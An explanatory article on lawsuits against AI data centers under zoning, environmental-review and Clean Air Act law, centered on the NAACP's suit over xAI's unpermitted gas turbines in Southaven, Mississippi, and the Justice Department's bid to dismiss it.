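# Environmental and Permitting Lawsuits Against AI Data Centers

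## The permits a data center needs and how a lawsuit can stop it

Environmental and permitting lawsuits against AI data centers challenge the buildings where companies train and run AI models, and the power plants beside them. The plaintiffs are mostly residents, civil rights groups and environmental organizations. They rely on clean air and clean water statutes, zoning codes, and rules that make a public body study a project's effects before approving it, all of which are much older than the industry. Most of the cases are American, and many are still pending. The law firm Arnold & Porter surveyed these lawsuits in August 2026 and found that challenges to local zoning decisions were the most common kind (*Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless*, 2026).

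People in the AI industry often measure frontier compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the most capable models, by the power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A court order that keeps a 500 MW site offline for a year therefore removes 500 MW of compute for that year, unless the company runs the same machines somewhere else.

No American agency issues a "data center permit". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided against setting nationwide environmental standards for AI data centers. In *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that decision to leave developers with varying state and local rules and more private lawsuits. States and localities make most siting decisions, and no single federal requirement covers every project, according to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025)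 by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research office. Opponents therefore sue over individual approvals.

### From farmland to operation

Suppose a developer wants to put a 500 MW data center on farmland at the edge of a small city. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its suit over xAI's gas turbines near Memphis, estimates that generators of about that total size could supply 400,000 homes. The developer would probably not buy the land outright. Developers often sign an option, or a contract that depends on the zoning, because the local code may reserve the land for something else.

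**Zoning.** Zoning codes typically allow a development in one of three ways: by right, by conditional use or by special exception, according to the National League of Cities (2025), an association of municipal governments. By-right approval is automatic for a project that meets the written criteria. Local officials therefore have no chance to attach conditions, a drawback noted in *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter local control. A conditional use permit, which many codes call a special use permit, comes from a zoning board that can set conditions first. The board can also revoke the permit if the owner breaks them, according to the institute's companion guide, *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers*. Older codes often do not mention data centers, so officials have to improvise.

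If none of these routes allows a data center on the farmland, the developer needs a rezoning, in which the local government changes the uses allowed on a piece of land. The elected county board or city council votes on it, normally after published notice and a public hearing. Neighbors who oppose the rezoning can challenge it in state court. According to Arnold & Porter's survey, they usually complain about notice, saying that the county advertised the hearing badly, did not let the public see the proposed ordinance beforehand, or left too few days between publication and the vote. Others argue that the rezoning contradicts the locality's own comprehensive plan, or that it is "spot zoning", special treatment for a single parcel. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which campaigns on data center land use, considers local zoning the best chance residents get to influence a project,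 and sometimes the only one.

**Environmental review** is a study of a project's effects that some laws require before a public body approves it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before any major action of its own that would significantly affect the environment. A shorter environmental assessment is enough if it finds no significant impact. A county rezoning is not a federal action, so NEPA applies to the imagined project only if a federal agency has to act, for instance by permitting fill in a wetland. Many states have their own statutes modeled on NEPA, which lawyers call "little NEPA" statutes; LexBlog, a legal publishing network, gives the California Environmental Quality Act as an example. Under these statutes, the city or county that will vote on the project often runs the study itself. Residents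 and environmental groups can then sue on the ground that the city or county exempted part of the project, left out the power plant that will serve it, or did only the shorter study when the law required the longer one. In a state with no such statute, the project as a whole may never be studied.

**Air permits.** The Congressional Research Service says some developers have reported that supplying their own power would be faster than getting it from the grid, so the imagined developer plans a row of gas turbines beside the building. If the grid could deliver 500 MW on opening day, the site would burn fuel only in its backup generators.

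The Clean Air Act requires a developer to get a permit before building a new stationary source of pollution. Which permit depends on how much the plant could emit and how clean the local air is. A plant is a major source if its potential emissions pass a legal threshold, which for turbines of this kind is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, according to the NAACP's brief. In an area that meets national air standards, a new major source needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit. If the area fails the standard for a pollutant, the plant needs a nonattainment permit for that pollutant, and the threshold can be far lower. In one part of Texas it is 50 tons of nitrogen oxides, according to Amy Harder's Axios article *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026). Plants below the threshold need only a minor source permit, which is quicker to get.

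Regulators count potential emissions, so a turbine with no legal limit on its hours is treated as if it ran all year. The NAACP's expert calculated that 27 turbines at xAI's Mississippi site, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, could emit about 1,730 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly seven times the major source threshold. For emergency generators, however, EPA's web page for developers, *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, points to guidance that sets a default assumption of 500 hours a year, which helps keep many backup fleets classified as minor sources. Until recently, air permitting for data centers was nearly all about backup generators. Of the 184 construction air permits that Virginia had on file for its data centers in November 2025, the vast majority dealt with backup diesels.

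A developer can also stay minor by accepting an enforceable cap that holds potential emissions under the threshold, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor source". The law firm Gibson Dunn explains the term to its clients in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*. Opponents watch for a more suspect approach, in which two companies at one site each apply for a minor permit although together they would be a major source. Rives (2026) reports in an S&P Global article, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*, that community groups have argued this is happening in Georgia and that others have made the same argument about a project in North Carolina.

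Both sides care about the category because a PSD permit is demanding. The applicant has to show through air modeling that the plant will not push the area past national air quality standards, and has to meet an emission limit called best available control technology (BACT). The permitting agency sets this limit case by case, at the greatest reduction it judges achievable after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts. For gas turbines, meeting it generally requires selective catalytic reduction, which is often designed to remove more than 90 percent of nitrogen oxides. The applicant needs the permit before construction starts, which is a problem for a company in a hurry to open. A major source also needs an operating permit under Title V of the Act, which it must renew at least every five years.

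State and local agencies issue most of these permits under a state implementation plan, the state's own air rules. Once the EPA approves the plan, its rules become enforceable under federal law, so a breach of a state regulation can be heard in federal court. In 2026 the EPA proposed to drop the federal minimum for public notice of minor permits, and Rives reported at the end of August that the agency was finalizing the change. A separate proposal would let developers do more building before they receive a permit, and the EPA still listed it as a proposed rule on October 1, 2026.

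**Water.** A data center's water needs depend heavily on its cooling system. Arnold & Porter cite a figure of about 2 million liters a day for a large data center. A city utility may agree to supply the water, or a state agency may grant a permit to pump it from a well or river. Clearing several hundred acres also requires a stormwater permit under the Clean Water Act, and filling a wetland requires a permit that in most states comes from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. Opponents can challenge the permits or sue over unlawful discharges. They have fewer grounds to challenge a utility's agreement to supply water, which may be one reason the American water claims in Arnold & Porter's survey tend to concern pollution, although the public argument is mostly about consumption.

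**Grid connection.** A data center that draws several hundred megawatts usually connects to the high-voltage transmission system. The transmission provider, or the local utility if it owns the equipment, studies whether the grid can carry the load and what upgrades it needs. This study has no standard federal process, and on-site turbines go through a separate process under state or local rules. Neighbors have little say in either process. Some have instead argued to state utility commissions that a company selling on-site power to a data center is a utility and needs approval. South Carolina's regulators rejected one such appeal in August 2026.

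The developer seeks most of these approvals at once, and the slowest one determines when the data center can open. A lawsuit is most damaging when it challenges an approval the developer needs in order to build.

### Suing the county and suing the company

A plaintiff can go after the public body that granted an approval or the company that operates the site.

In a suit against the public body, the judge generally reviews the decision using the record that the county or agency had in front of it. The judge asks whether the county or agency had the power to act, took the steps the law required and had some reasonable basis for its choice. The judge does not decide whether the county should have a data center. Deadlines for suing are short, often about a month from the decision, so a group that organizes only when construction begins may be too late.

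The main tool against the company is the citizen suit, which a statute lets private parties bring against someone who breaks an environmental law. For air pollution, section 7604 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets any person sue over a violation of an emission limit 60 days after notifying the EPA, the state and the alleged violator. The suit cannot start if the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court. A separate clause allows suits without the 60-day wait against anyone who builds, or proposes to build, a major source without the required permit.

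A company does not have a complete defense just because the state told it that no permit was necessary. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Meskill, revived a citizen suit against the builder of a factory even though New York's environmental agency had decided that construction could go ahead without a particular permit. The ruling binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but judges elsewhere can follow it.

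Penalties in a citizen suit go to a U.S. Treasury fund for air enforcement, not to the neighbors who sued, although the judge may direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit health or the environment. The court can also make the company pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, which makes such suits affordable for nonprofit groups. Residents who want compensation for noise or fumes have to bring an ordinary nuisance claim. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the EPA, after giving notice, order a violator to comply, impose a penalty or go to court.

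Any plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, the right to bring a case. The Supreme Court's test requires an actual or imminent injury, a link from that injury to the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would remedy it. An organization can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them has standing, the case fits the organization's purposes, and the member need not take part personally. This is why plaintiffs in pollution cases often describe their gardens, porches and asthma in court papers. Someone who lives half a mile downwind of the turbines has a good claim to standing, but believing that AI is advancing too fast doesn't give standing to someone three states away, however strong the argument. People who want to slow AI can therefore use these laws only through people who live near the site. State courts have their own rules, some of them looser.

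### Stopping work before the verdict

A lawsuit can easily take longer than construction. Batt (2026) writes in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* that a legal victory can achieve little if the court rules against an environmental review after the building is complete. Plaintiffs therefore ask early for an interim order, which stops an activity while the court decides the case. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies and usually lasts until the judge can hold a full hearing. A preliminary injunction normally lasts until the end of the case.

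Federal judges apply a four-part test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides tips its way;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar exercises off southern California until it wrote an environmental impact statement. The lower courts agreed, partly on the view that plaintiffs with a strong case need to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required plaintiffs to show that harm is likely. It also held that even likely harm to whales and other marine mammals would not have justified the restrictions, because the public interest in a trained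 fleet plainly outweighed it. Justice Ginsburg dissented, preferring a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim makes up for a weaker showing of harm.

At the 500 MW site, plaintiffs can meet the first part most easily if they can point to a missing permit. It is harder if they argue that a study was inadequate. On the second part, they can cite an earlier Supreme Court case, quoted in the NAACP's brief, which said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". The developer's case is usually strongest on the other two parts, where it can weigh idle equipment, lost jobs and national priorities against the neighbors' risk. A judge may also require the plaintiff to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. No residents' association could cover the cost of idling a data center, so plaintiffs ask the court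 to waive the bond. State courts use their own tests, which are often similar to this one.

A halt stops construction or the operation of machines for as long as it lasts. A court can impose one through an injunction, and a state regulator can issue a stop-work order without any lawsuit. If a court instead voids a rezoning or permit, the approval loses its legal force and the land returns to its previous status, but the county or agency can usually redo the process properly and approve the same project. A fine leaves the site running. A company spending billions of dollars to open early may treat a fine as just another expense, so plaintiffs who care about the air will want an injunction as well.

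### Why the question is usually procedure

Much of this law sets the procedure public bodies must follow and leaves the decision to them. In *Winter* the Supreme Court repeated its earlier holding that "NEPA itself does not mandate particular results." An agency may therefore go ahead with a project after honestly studying the damage it will cause. Judges are similarly reluctant to second-guess zoning decisions, because voters elect the county board to weigh tax revenue against farmland. So a plaintiff who thinks the project is a bad idea ends up arguing about procedural errors, such as the date of a newspaper notice.

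Air law is the main exception because it sets substantive limits. A plant that cannot meet the best available control technology (BACT) requirement and the national air standards cannot lawfully run. But these rules limit emissions, and a developer who can afford cleaner equipment can generally comply. Judges in Clean Air Act cases do not decide whether the country needs more computing capacity.

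A procedural win can stop a project even though the court orders only a repeat of the procedure. A second vote takes months, and an election may change the board in the meantime. Lenders may lose patience, or the AI company that planned to rent the building may sign with someone else.

### Delayed, abandoned or moved

How a stopped project affects AI depends on which of three outcomes follows. The project is delayed if the developer later builds the same capacity at the same site, and abandoned if the developer gives up the site. The capacity is displaced if it is built at another site instead.

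If a lawsuit delays the imagined 500 MW data center by 18 months, the world loses 750 megawatt-years of computing, and the loss stops once the data center opens. If the company drops the site and opens 500 MW in another state six months behind the original schedule, the loss is 250 megawatt-years. The loss continues only if the company drops the site and never replaces it, in which case it is 500 megawatt-years for every year the data center would have operated.

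For the neighbors, by contrast, a project that moves away is as good as one that is canceled, and their lawyers can fairly call either a win. Public tallies often count projects the same way. Data Center Watch, a tracker that Rives cites, counted 75 data centers worth an estimated $130 billion that local opposition "disrupted" in the first three months of 2026. Estimating the lost compute would require knowing how many of the 75 will open late and how many have already moved to another county.

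## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. For each of them it started running gas turbines before it had an air permit. Civil rights and environmental groups challenged the permit for Colossus 1 before a county board, which dismissed their appeal without deciding it. The turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and over those the NAACP went to federal court. On October 30, 2026, a judge there rejected xAI's main argument for not needing a permit. By then xAI had more than tripled the number of turbines it first put at Southaven.

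### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI brought the first turbines to Colossus 1 in 2024. By the spring of 2025 people in Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood of Memphis, were fighting the pollution, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in the later Southaven case. The SELC, which represents the NAACP, says that xAI installed and ran at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site without permits. That figure comes from an SELC statement that TechCrunch published and that appears again in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

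In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits in Memphis, gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, fewer than half the number in the SELC's statement. All 15 are SMT-130s made by Solar. The permit requires best available control technology (BACT), which the NAACP notes meant selective catalytic reduction for these turbines.

The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed the health department's permit. On December 15, 2025, the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline of the dispute. A case is moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, so the board did not decide whether the department had issued the permit properly. The dismissal also left open whether xAI had broken the law by running turbines before it had a permit.

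The Memphis permit helped xAI's opponents. Some of the Southaven turbines are the same model as those in Memphis, a few miles away, so the NAACP could cite the permit as an example of treating these turbines as a source of regulated pollution and requiring modern controls on them.

### The Southaven plant

In July 2025 MZX Tech, a subsidiary of xAI, acquired land in Southaven about a mile from the Colossus 2 data center and planned to build a power plant there to supply it. Much of what the public knows about the next few months comes from exhibits the NAACP filed in court, many of which are xAI's letters and project updates.

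On July 25, xAI's vice president of operations told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), the state's air regulator, that the company would begin with "temporary" gas turbines and no permit. MDEQ replied on July 29 in a two-paragraph letter, agreeing that the turbines were exempt because they were "mobile" (each would stay on a flatbed trailer) and "temporary" (each would be at the site for less than 12 months). xAI had started construction by August 1.

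The site had 18 turbines by the end of August, and all 18 were powering the data center by November. xAI had added nine more by December, for a total of 27 with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. These counts come from documents that xAI's side or the regulator produced, so they are hard to dispute. Aerial photographs from April 14, 2026, the day the NAACP filed its lawsuit, showed 33 turbines. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* put the number at 59 in June 2026. This is the plaintiffs' lawyers' own count, as Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the SELC represent the NAACP.

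xAI meanwhile applied for a permit for a different set of turbines, which it intends to keep. MZX Tech filed the application on August 22, 2025, and revised it in January. At a public hearing on February 17, 2026, nobody spoke in favor, according to a Mississippi Today report quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. The state's Permit Board approved the plan unanimously on March 10, and MZX Tech had its PSD permit the next day. It covers 41 turbines with a total capacity of roughly 1.2 GW, according to Particle.news' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI’s 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*. That permit is under challenge as well. In April the SELC appealed it on behalf of the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green and a third group, the Safe and Sound Coalition, as it announced in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*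 (2026).

By a rough estimate from these dates, the exemption gave xAI at least four extra months of power from Southaven. The permit for the permanent turbines took about six and a half months, and a company may not start building a major source until it has the permit. If xAI had sought a permit for the first turbines in the same way, Colossus 2 could not have drawn power from Southaven before the middle of March 2026, but xAI had 18 turbines running there in November 2025. The gain was probably a good deal more than four months, because xAI would still have had to build the plant after getting the permit.

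The March permit does not settle the lawsuit, which concerns the turbines that were already there. Under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit later does not release a company from liability for building or running equipment without one.

### What makes a turbine mobile

Both sides agree that xAI had no permit for the trailer-mounted turbines. They dispute whether it needed one, which depends mostly on definitions.

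Mississippi's state implementation plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new "stationary source" of the main air pollutants, whether the source is major or minor. A stationary source is "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits or may emit a regulated pollutant. The plan exempts "mobile" sources but has no definition of the word. The NAACP fills the gap from federal law, as follows:

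1. The EPA defines a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine.
2. A turbine on a trailer is neither kind of vehicle, because it does not propel itself and does not carry or move anything.
3. It can therefore only be mobile if it is a nonroad engine. In the NAACP's view, the natural example of a nonroad engine is a generator small enough to carry or wheel around a building site.
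4. The Clean Air Act says that an engine is not a nonroad engine if it falls under section 111 of the Act. Section 111 is where the EPA gets its power to set national emission standards for new equipment of a given type.
5. The EPA has a section 111 standard for combustion turbines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour.
6. The Southaven turbines are larger than that, so they are stationary.

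The threshold in the sixth step is 10 million Btu an hour, or about 2.9 MW of heat. The first 27 turbines at Southaven average about 18 MW of electricity each. Because a turbine always burns more energy than it delivers, an average unit must burn at least six times the threshold.

The NAACP also describes how large and well anchored the turbines are. An SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and another model on the site weighs more than twice as much. xAI set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas lines, water lines and 17 transformers. These facts make the word "mobile" sound odd, but the argument from definitions would apply equally to a turbine of the same power that could easily be moved on its trailer.

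The EPA announced revised national standards for new turbines on January 9, 2026, and published them on January 15. The rule explicitly counts a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The agency said it had historically regulated combustion turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable".

The rule came after xAI had installed the first 27 turbines, so it matters whether the EPA was changing the law or restating it. *Wiki/Primary documents* describes the rule as closing a loophole, which would mean the loophole existed in 2025. But the NAACP quotes the same definition, including the words about mounting a turbine on a vehicle, from the EPA's older turbine standard. The evidence favors the NAACP's position that the rule restated existing law. A careful lawyer could have worked out the EPA's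 position in July 2025, although it would have been easier six months later.

### Whether time on site matters

MDEQ's other reason was that each turbine would be removed within 12 months. According to the NAACP, neither xAI nor MDEQ cited any law that exempts turbines based on how long they stay. The 12-month limit most likely comes from the EPA's definition of a nonroad engine, under which a portable engine loses that status if it stays in one place for more than 12 months. That definition doesn't help xAI much, because it excludes any turbine that falls under a section 111 standard, however briefly the turbine stays.

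Mississippi's plan also addresses facilities that will be at a site only temporarily. The Permit Board can issue such a facility a statewide permit or one that covers several locations, but the operator still has to get a permit.

The federal rules do consider permanence in one place. A company needs its PSD permit before it begins "actual construction", which the rules define as on-site work "of a permanent nature", such as laying foundations or underground pipes. A company that had only parked trailers might argue that it had never begun construction. The NAACP answers that argument with its list of pads, pipes and transformers.

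The NAACP also objects on practical grounds that if the time limit applies separately to each turbine, a company could replace every trailer with a new one after 11 months and run a large power plant indefinitely without a permit. Nothing in MDEQ's letter, as the NAACP describes it, would prevent this.

### xAI's defense

xAI's position is more sympathetic than the definitions suggest. It asked the state regulator before it built anything and got a written answer in its favor. The regulator has stood by that answer. In a letter that supported xAI's side of the case, Governor Tate Reeves wrote that MDEQ had authorized the trailer-mounted turbines in writing until the permanent ones were ready, and had determined that they were "mobile sources", according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, a news report on the case. A company can reasonably ask what more it should have done.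 Courts have long held that the government must give people fair notice of what the law forbids before it punishes them, and here the only notice xAI had from its regulator was that it could go ahead.

Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (April 2026) argued that neither the state nor DeSoto County had required a permit, which "significantly complicates, if not ends," any claim that xAI broke the law. It added that a citizen suit must concern a violation of an "emission standard or limitation" and cannot be used to fill "perceived gaps in regulatory coverage". It took the EPA's January rule as a further sign that the law on turbines was unsettled, and argued that this uncertainty should favor xAI.

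The argument about the wording of the citizen suit provision is weak. The Clean Air Act defines "emission standard or limitation" broadly enough to include a permit requirement, and its separate clause on major sources built without a permit does not depend on that phrase. The argument from the state's approval is better, but it assumes that MDEQ had the power to decide the matter. The NAACP disputes this, saying that a state agency cannot exempt a source that the Act requires to have a permit, as Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* reported when the group sued. The Act also imposes strict liability, so a company can violate it without intent or carelessness. On that view, xAI's good faith could affect the size of a penalty but would not remove the need for a permit.

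In June 2026 xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Besides the mobile-source argument, it made several arguments that would block the lawsuit however the turbines are classified. It said that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members, and that Congress had given the states "primary responsibility" for carrying out air quality standards. It also challenged citizen suits in general, arguing that only the executive branch can enforce federal law. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) notes that other companies had already tried that argument, including in two cases that the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) also filed a motion supporting xAI in June.

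### The ruling of October 30, 2026

Judge Debra M. Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi rejected all of these arguments. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She wrote that the plan adopts federal rules on this point and that the Southaven plant does not qualify under them, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Her reasoning is essentially the NAACP's. The sentence summarizing her reasons, quoted by Bot Mutiny, addresses mobile sources but does not mention a separate exemption for temporary ones.

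The judge found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, as Stan reports, but that the court did not have to follow that position. The letter does not determine what the law requires, but it is evidence of what the state told xAI. When the court considers penalties, xAI may be able to use the letter again to show that it relied on the regulator.

She also held that the Clean Air Act gives the NAACP the right to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). On the constitutional question, she reasoned that people who bring citizen suits act "on their own behalf, in their own name", and so are not using the government's executive power.

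The ruling could matter to other companies that power data centers with trailer-mounted turbines. Before it came out, Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* said that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sometimes enforce the Act even where a state agency has signed off. Developers now have reason to rely less on a favorable letter from a state regulator. However, a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and a case in another state would involve that state's plan, which may treat mobile sources differently.

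Judge Brown has not found that xAI violated the Clean Air Act. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove those claims, including who operates the plant and how much it could emit. This shouldn't be very hard, since MZX Tech's name is on the deed and the manufacturers publish the turbines' specifications. The ruling leaves xAI without its main defense on the permits unless a higher court disagrees. As of November 22, 2026, the ruling was the latest development on the plaintiffs' lawyers' case page, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

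### How much the turbines could emit

Nearly all the pollution figures quoted for Southaven are potential emissions, which assume that the turbines run all year at full power with whatever controls they have. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines run, for how long, and at what power.

The table gives the main estimates in tons a year. An engineer working for the NAACP calculated the estimates for the turbines without permits. The figure for the permitted turbines is a projection from MZX Tech's own air quality study, which the NAACP cites.

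| Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Fine particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 without permits (December 2025) | 495 MW | 1,732.71 | 588.26 | 181.62 |
| 33 without permits (April 2026) | not given | 2,507.96 | 837.08 | 236.36 |
| 41 with a permit (March 2026) | about 1,200 MW | about 425 | not given | not given |

Nitrogen oxides are the most important pollutants in this case. They irritate the airways and react in the air to form fine particles and ozone, the main ingredient of smog. At full power, the first 27 turbines would emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides, the major source threshold, in less than two months.

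The permitted plant would have more than twice the capacity of those 27 turbines but emit about a quarter of the nitrogen oxides, or roughly 0.35 tons per megawatt each year instead of 3.5. Selective catalytic reduction could account for about that tenfold difference, since its usual target is to remove over 90 percent of nitrogen oxides. The difference is also the best argument for the permit requirement, because it suggests that xAI could have had the same electricity with a tenth of the pollution.

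The six turbines that xAI added in the spring of 2026 seem to pollute more than the earlier ones. They raised total potential emissions by about 775 tons, or 129 tons per turbine, while the first 27 averaged 64 tons. The NAACP's engineer found that only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had proper controls for smog-forming pollution, so the six new ones are probably large models without those controls.

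No comparable breakdown exists for the 59 turbines that Earthjustice counted in June. After the October ruling, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gave an alleged annual total of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. That is about twice the estimate for 33 turbines, which would make sense for a plant that had nearly doubled in size. The alleged total is probably still a figure for potential emissions.

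The NAACP's brief calls the Southaven plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, but it compares what the turbines could emit in a year with the 743 tons that the next largest source actually emitted. The 27 turbines would have to emit about 43 percent of their potential to exceed 743 tons, and the 33 turbines about 30 percent. They may well have done so, because a data center needs power day and night. But some of the turbines could have been spares, and the NAACP's figures don't show how much each one ran.

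Nobody outside xAI seems to know how much the turbines emitted. A permit would have required the company to monitor emissions, so without one it also avoided producing the records that would answer the question. There is good evidence, however, that the turbines were running. A journalist for the news outlet Floodlight filmed them with a thermal camera on a drone nearly two weeks after the EPA's January rule, and Earthjustice's case page includes a frame from the footage.

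### What people near the plant breathe

Few air measurements around Memphis help show how the turbines have affected air quality. Residents have cited a University of Tennessee study that linked xAI's earlier use of turbines to more air pollution in the area, according to Particle.news. That study covered the turbines at Colossus 1, so it cannot show how much the Southaven plant emits. It is also hard to separate any one plant's effect from those of traffic, weather and other industry without air measurements taken nearby before the plant opened.

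The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto County and Shelby County an F for ozone in 2026. Because the air was already bad, a large new source of nitrogen oxides is a concern. The grades don't show that the turbines caused the problem, since ozone forms across a whole region from many sources. The federal government classes DeSoto County as meeting national air standards, so the plant needs a PSD permit rather than the stricter permit required in areas that fail those standards.

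MZX Tech's own computer modeling predicted that even the permitted turbines would raise pollution above what regulators call "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels for screening, so exceeding one means that the effect needs a closer look, not that the air is unsafe. Still, the turbines without permits could emit several times as much nitrogen oxide as the permitted ones, so they probably have some effect on the people who live within a mile.

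People living near the plant describe the effects mostly as worry and lost time outdoors. According to the NAACP's complaint, one member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the plant, wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Noise may be the most obvious problem for many neighbors, but the Clean Air Act permits in this case deal with pollution, and better pollution controls would not necessarily make the turbines quieter. A remedy for the noise would require a separate nuisance claim.

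### What the dispute has cost xAI

There is no public sign that the lawsuit has reduced xAI's running capacity. The site had 27 turbines on February 13, 2026, when the NAACP warned the company in the *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI Southaven Mississippi*. It had 33 when the NAACP sued 60 days later and, by Earthjustice's count, 59 in June, a month after the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction. In November, according to the case page, the plaintiffs were still asking the court to shut down the turbines.

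In Memphis, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines before receiving a county permit for 15. The permit made the remaining turbines cleaner. The number of turbines is a poor measure of how much computing Colossus 1 could do, because a data center can replace turbines with power from the grid.

The risk to xAI is still large. If a court ordered the first 27 turbines to stop for a year, xAI would lose 495 megawatt-years of electricity, about two-thirds of what the hypothetical 500 MW data center lost in its 18-month delay. xAI can reduce that risk by finishing the permitted plant and powering Colossus 2 from it instead. An order against the old turbines would then have little effect on xAI's computing, and the court would mainly have to decide how much xAI should pay for having run them.

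## The federal government's attempt to end the xAI suit, and what the court can order

For much of 2026, the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines also involved a dispute over whether the case could continue. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked Judge Brown to let the federal government join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it "with prejudice", which would stop the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. The request did not depend on whether xAI had broken the law.

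### How one plaintiff could dismiss another's case

The Clean Air Act allows the government to join a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". The Justice Department argued that a party that joins this way has all the rights of an original plaintiff. Under the federal rules of procedure, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. xAI had done neither, so the department argued that the government could join the case and drop all of it, even if the NAACP objected.

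That rule normally lets plaintiffs drop their own claims, so the department had to explain why the government could end the NAACP's suit. It pointed to the limits Congress placed on citizen suits, such as the notice requirement, the government's right to review any settlement, and the bar on suing once the EPA is prosecuting the same violation. The department reads these limits as proof that the government is the main enforcer and that citizens only fill gaps. It also cited *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), in which the Supreme Court worried about citizens seeking penalties that the EPA "chose to forgo".

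The comparison with *Gwaltney* is shaky. In the Supreme Court's example, the EPA had ordered the polluter to comply and agreed not to seek a fine, but nobody had ordered xAI to do anything. The limits on citizen suits also weaken the department's argument, because Congress gave the government a way to block a citizen suit, which is to prosecute the polluter itself. That provision would have little purpose if the government could block a suit just by objecting to it. The department replied that forcing it to prosecute a company would take away its freedom to decide that nobody should prosecute.

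That freedom is central to the department's constitutional argument. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power and the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The department says this power includes deciding which violations to leave alone. It accepts that Congress can let people sue over their own injuries, as employees do under civil rights law. But penalties in a Clean Air Act suit go to the Treasury, so the department calls them public fines that only the government should pursue. It quoted Justice Scalia, who wrote in his dissent in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that such suits turn a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA".

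The *Laidlaw* majority held that penalties paid to the Treasury can help a polluter's neighbors by deterring future violations. The department conceded that Judge Brown is bound by this holding but reserved the right to ask a higher court to overturn it. xAI had asked her to strike down citizen suits. The department argued instead that she should read a power of dismissal into the Act, because courts prefer interpretations that avoid serious constitutional doubts.

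### The military's use of Grok

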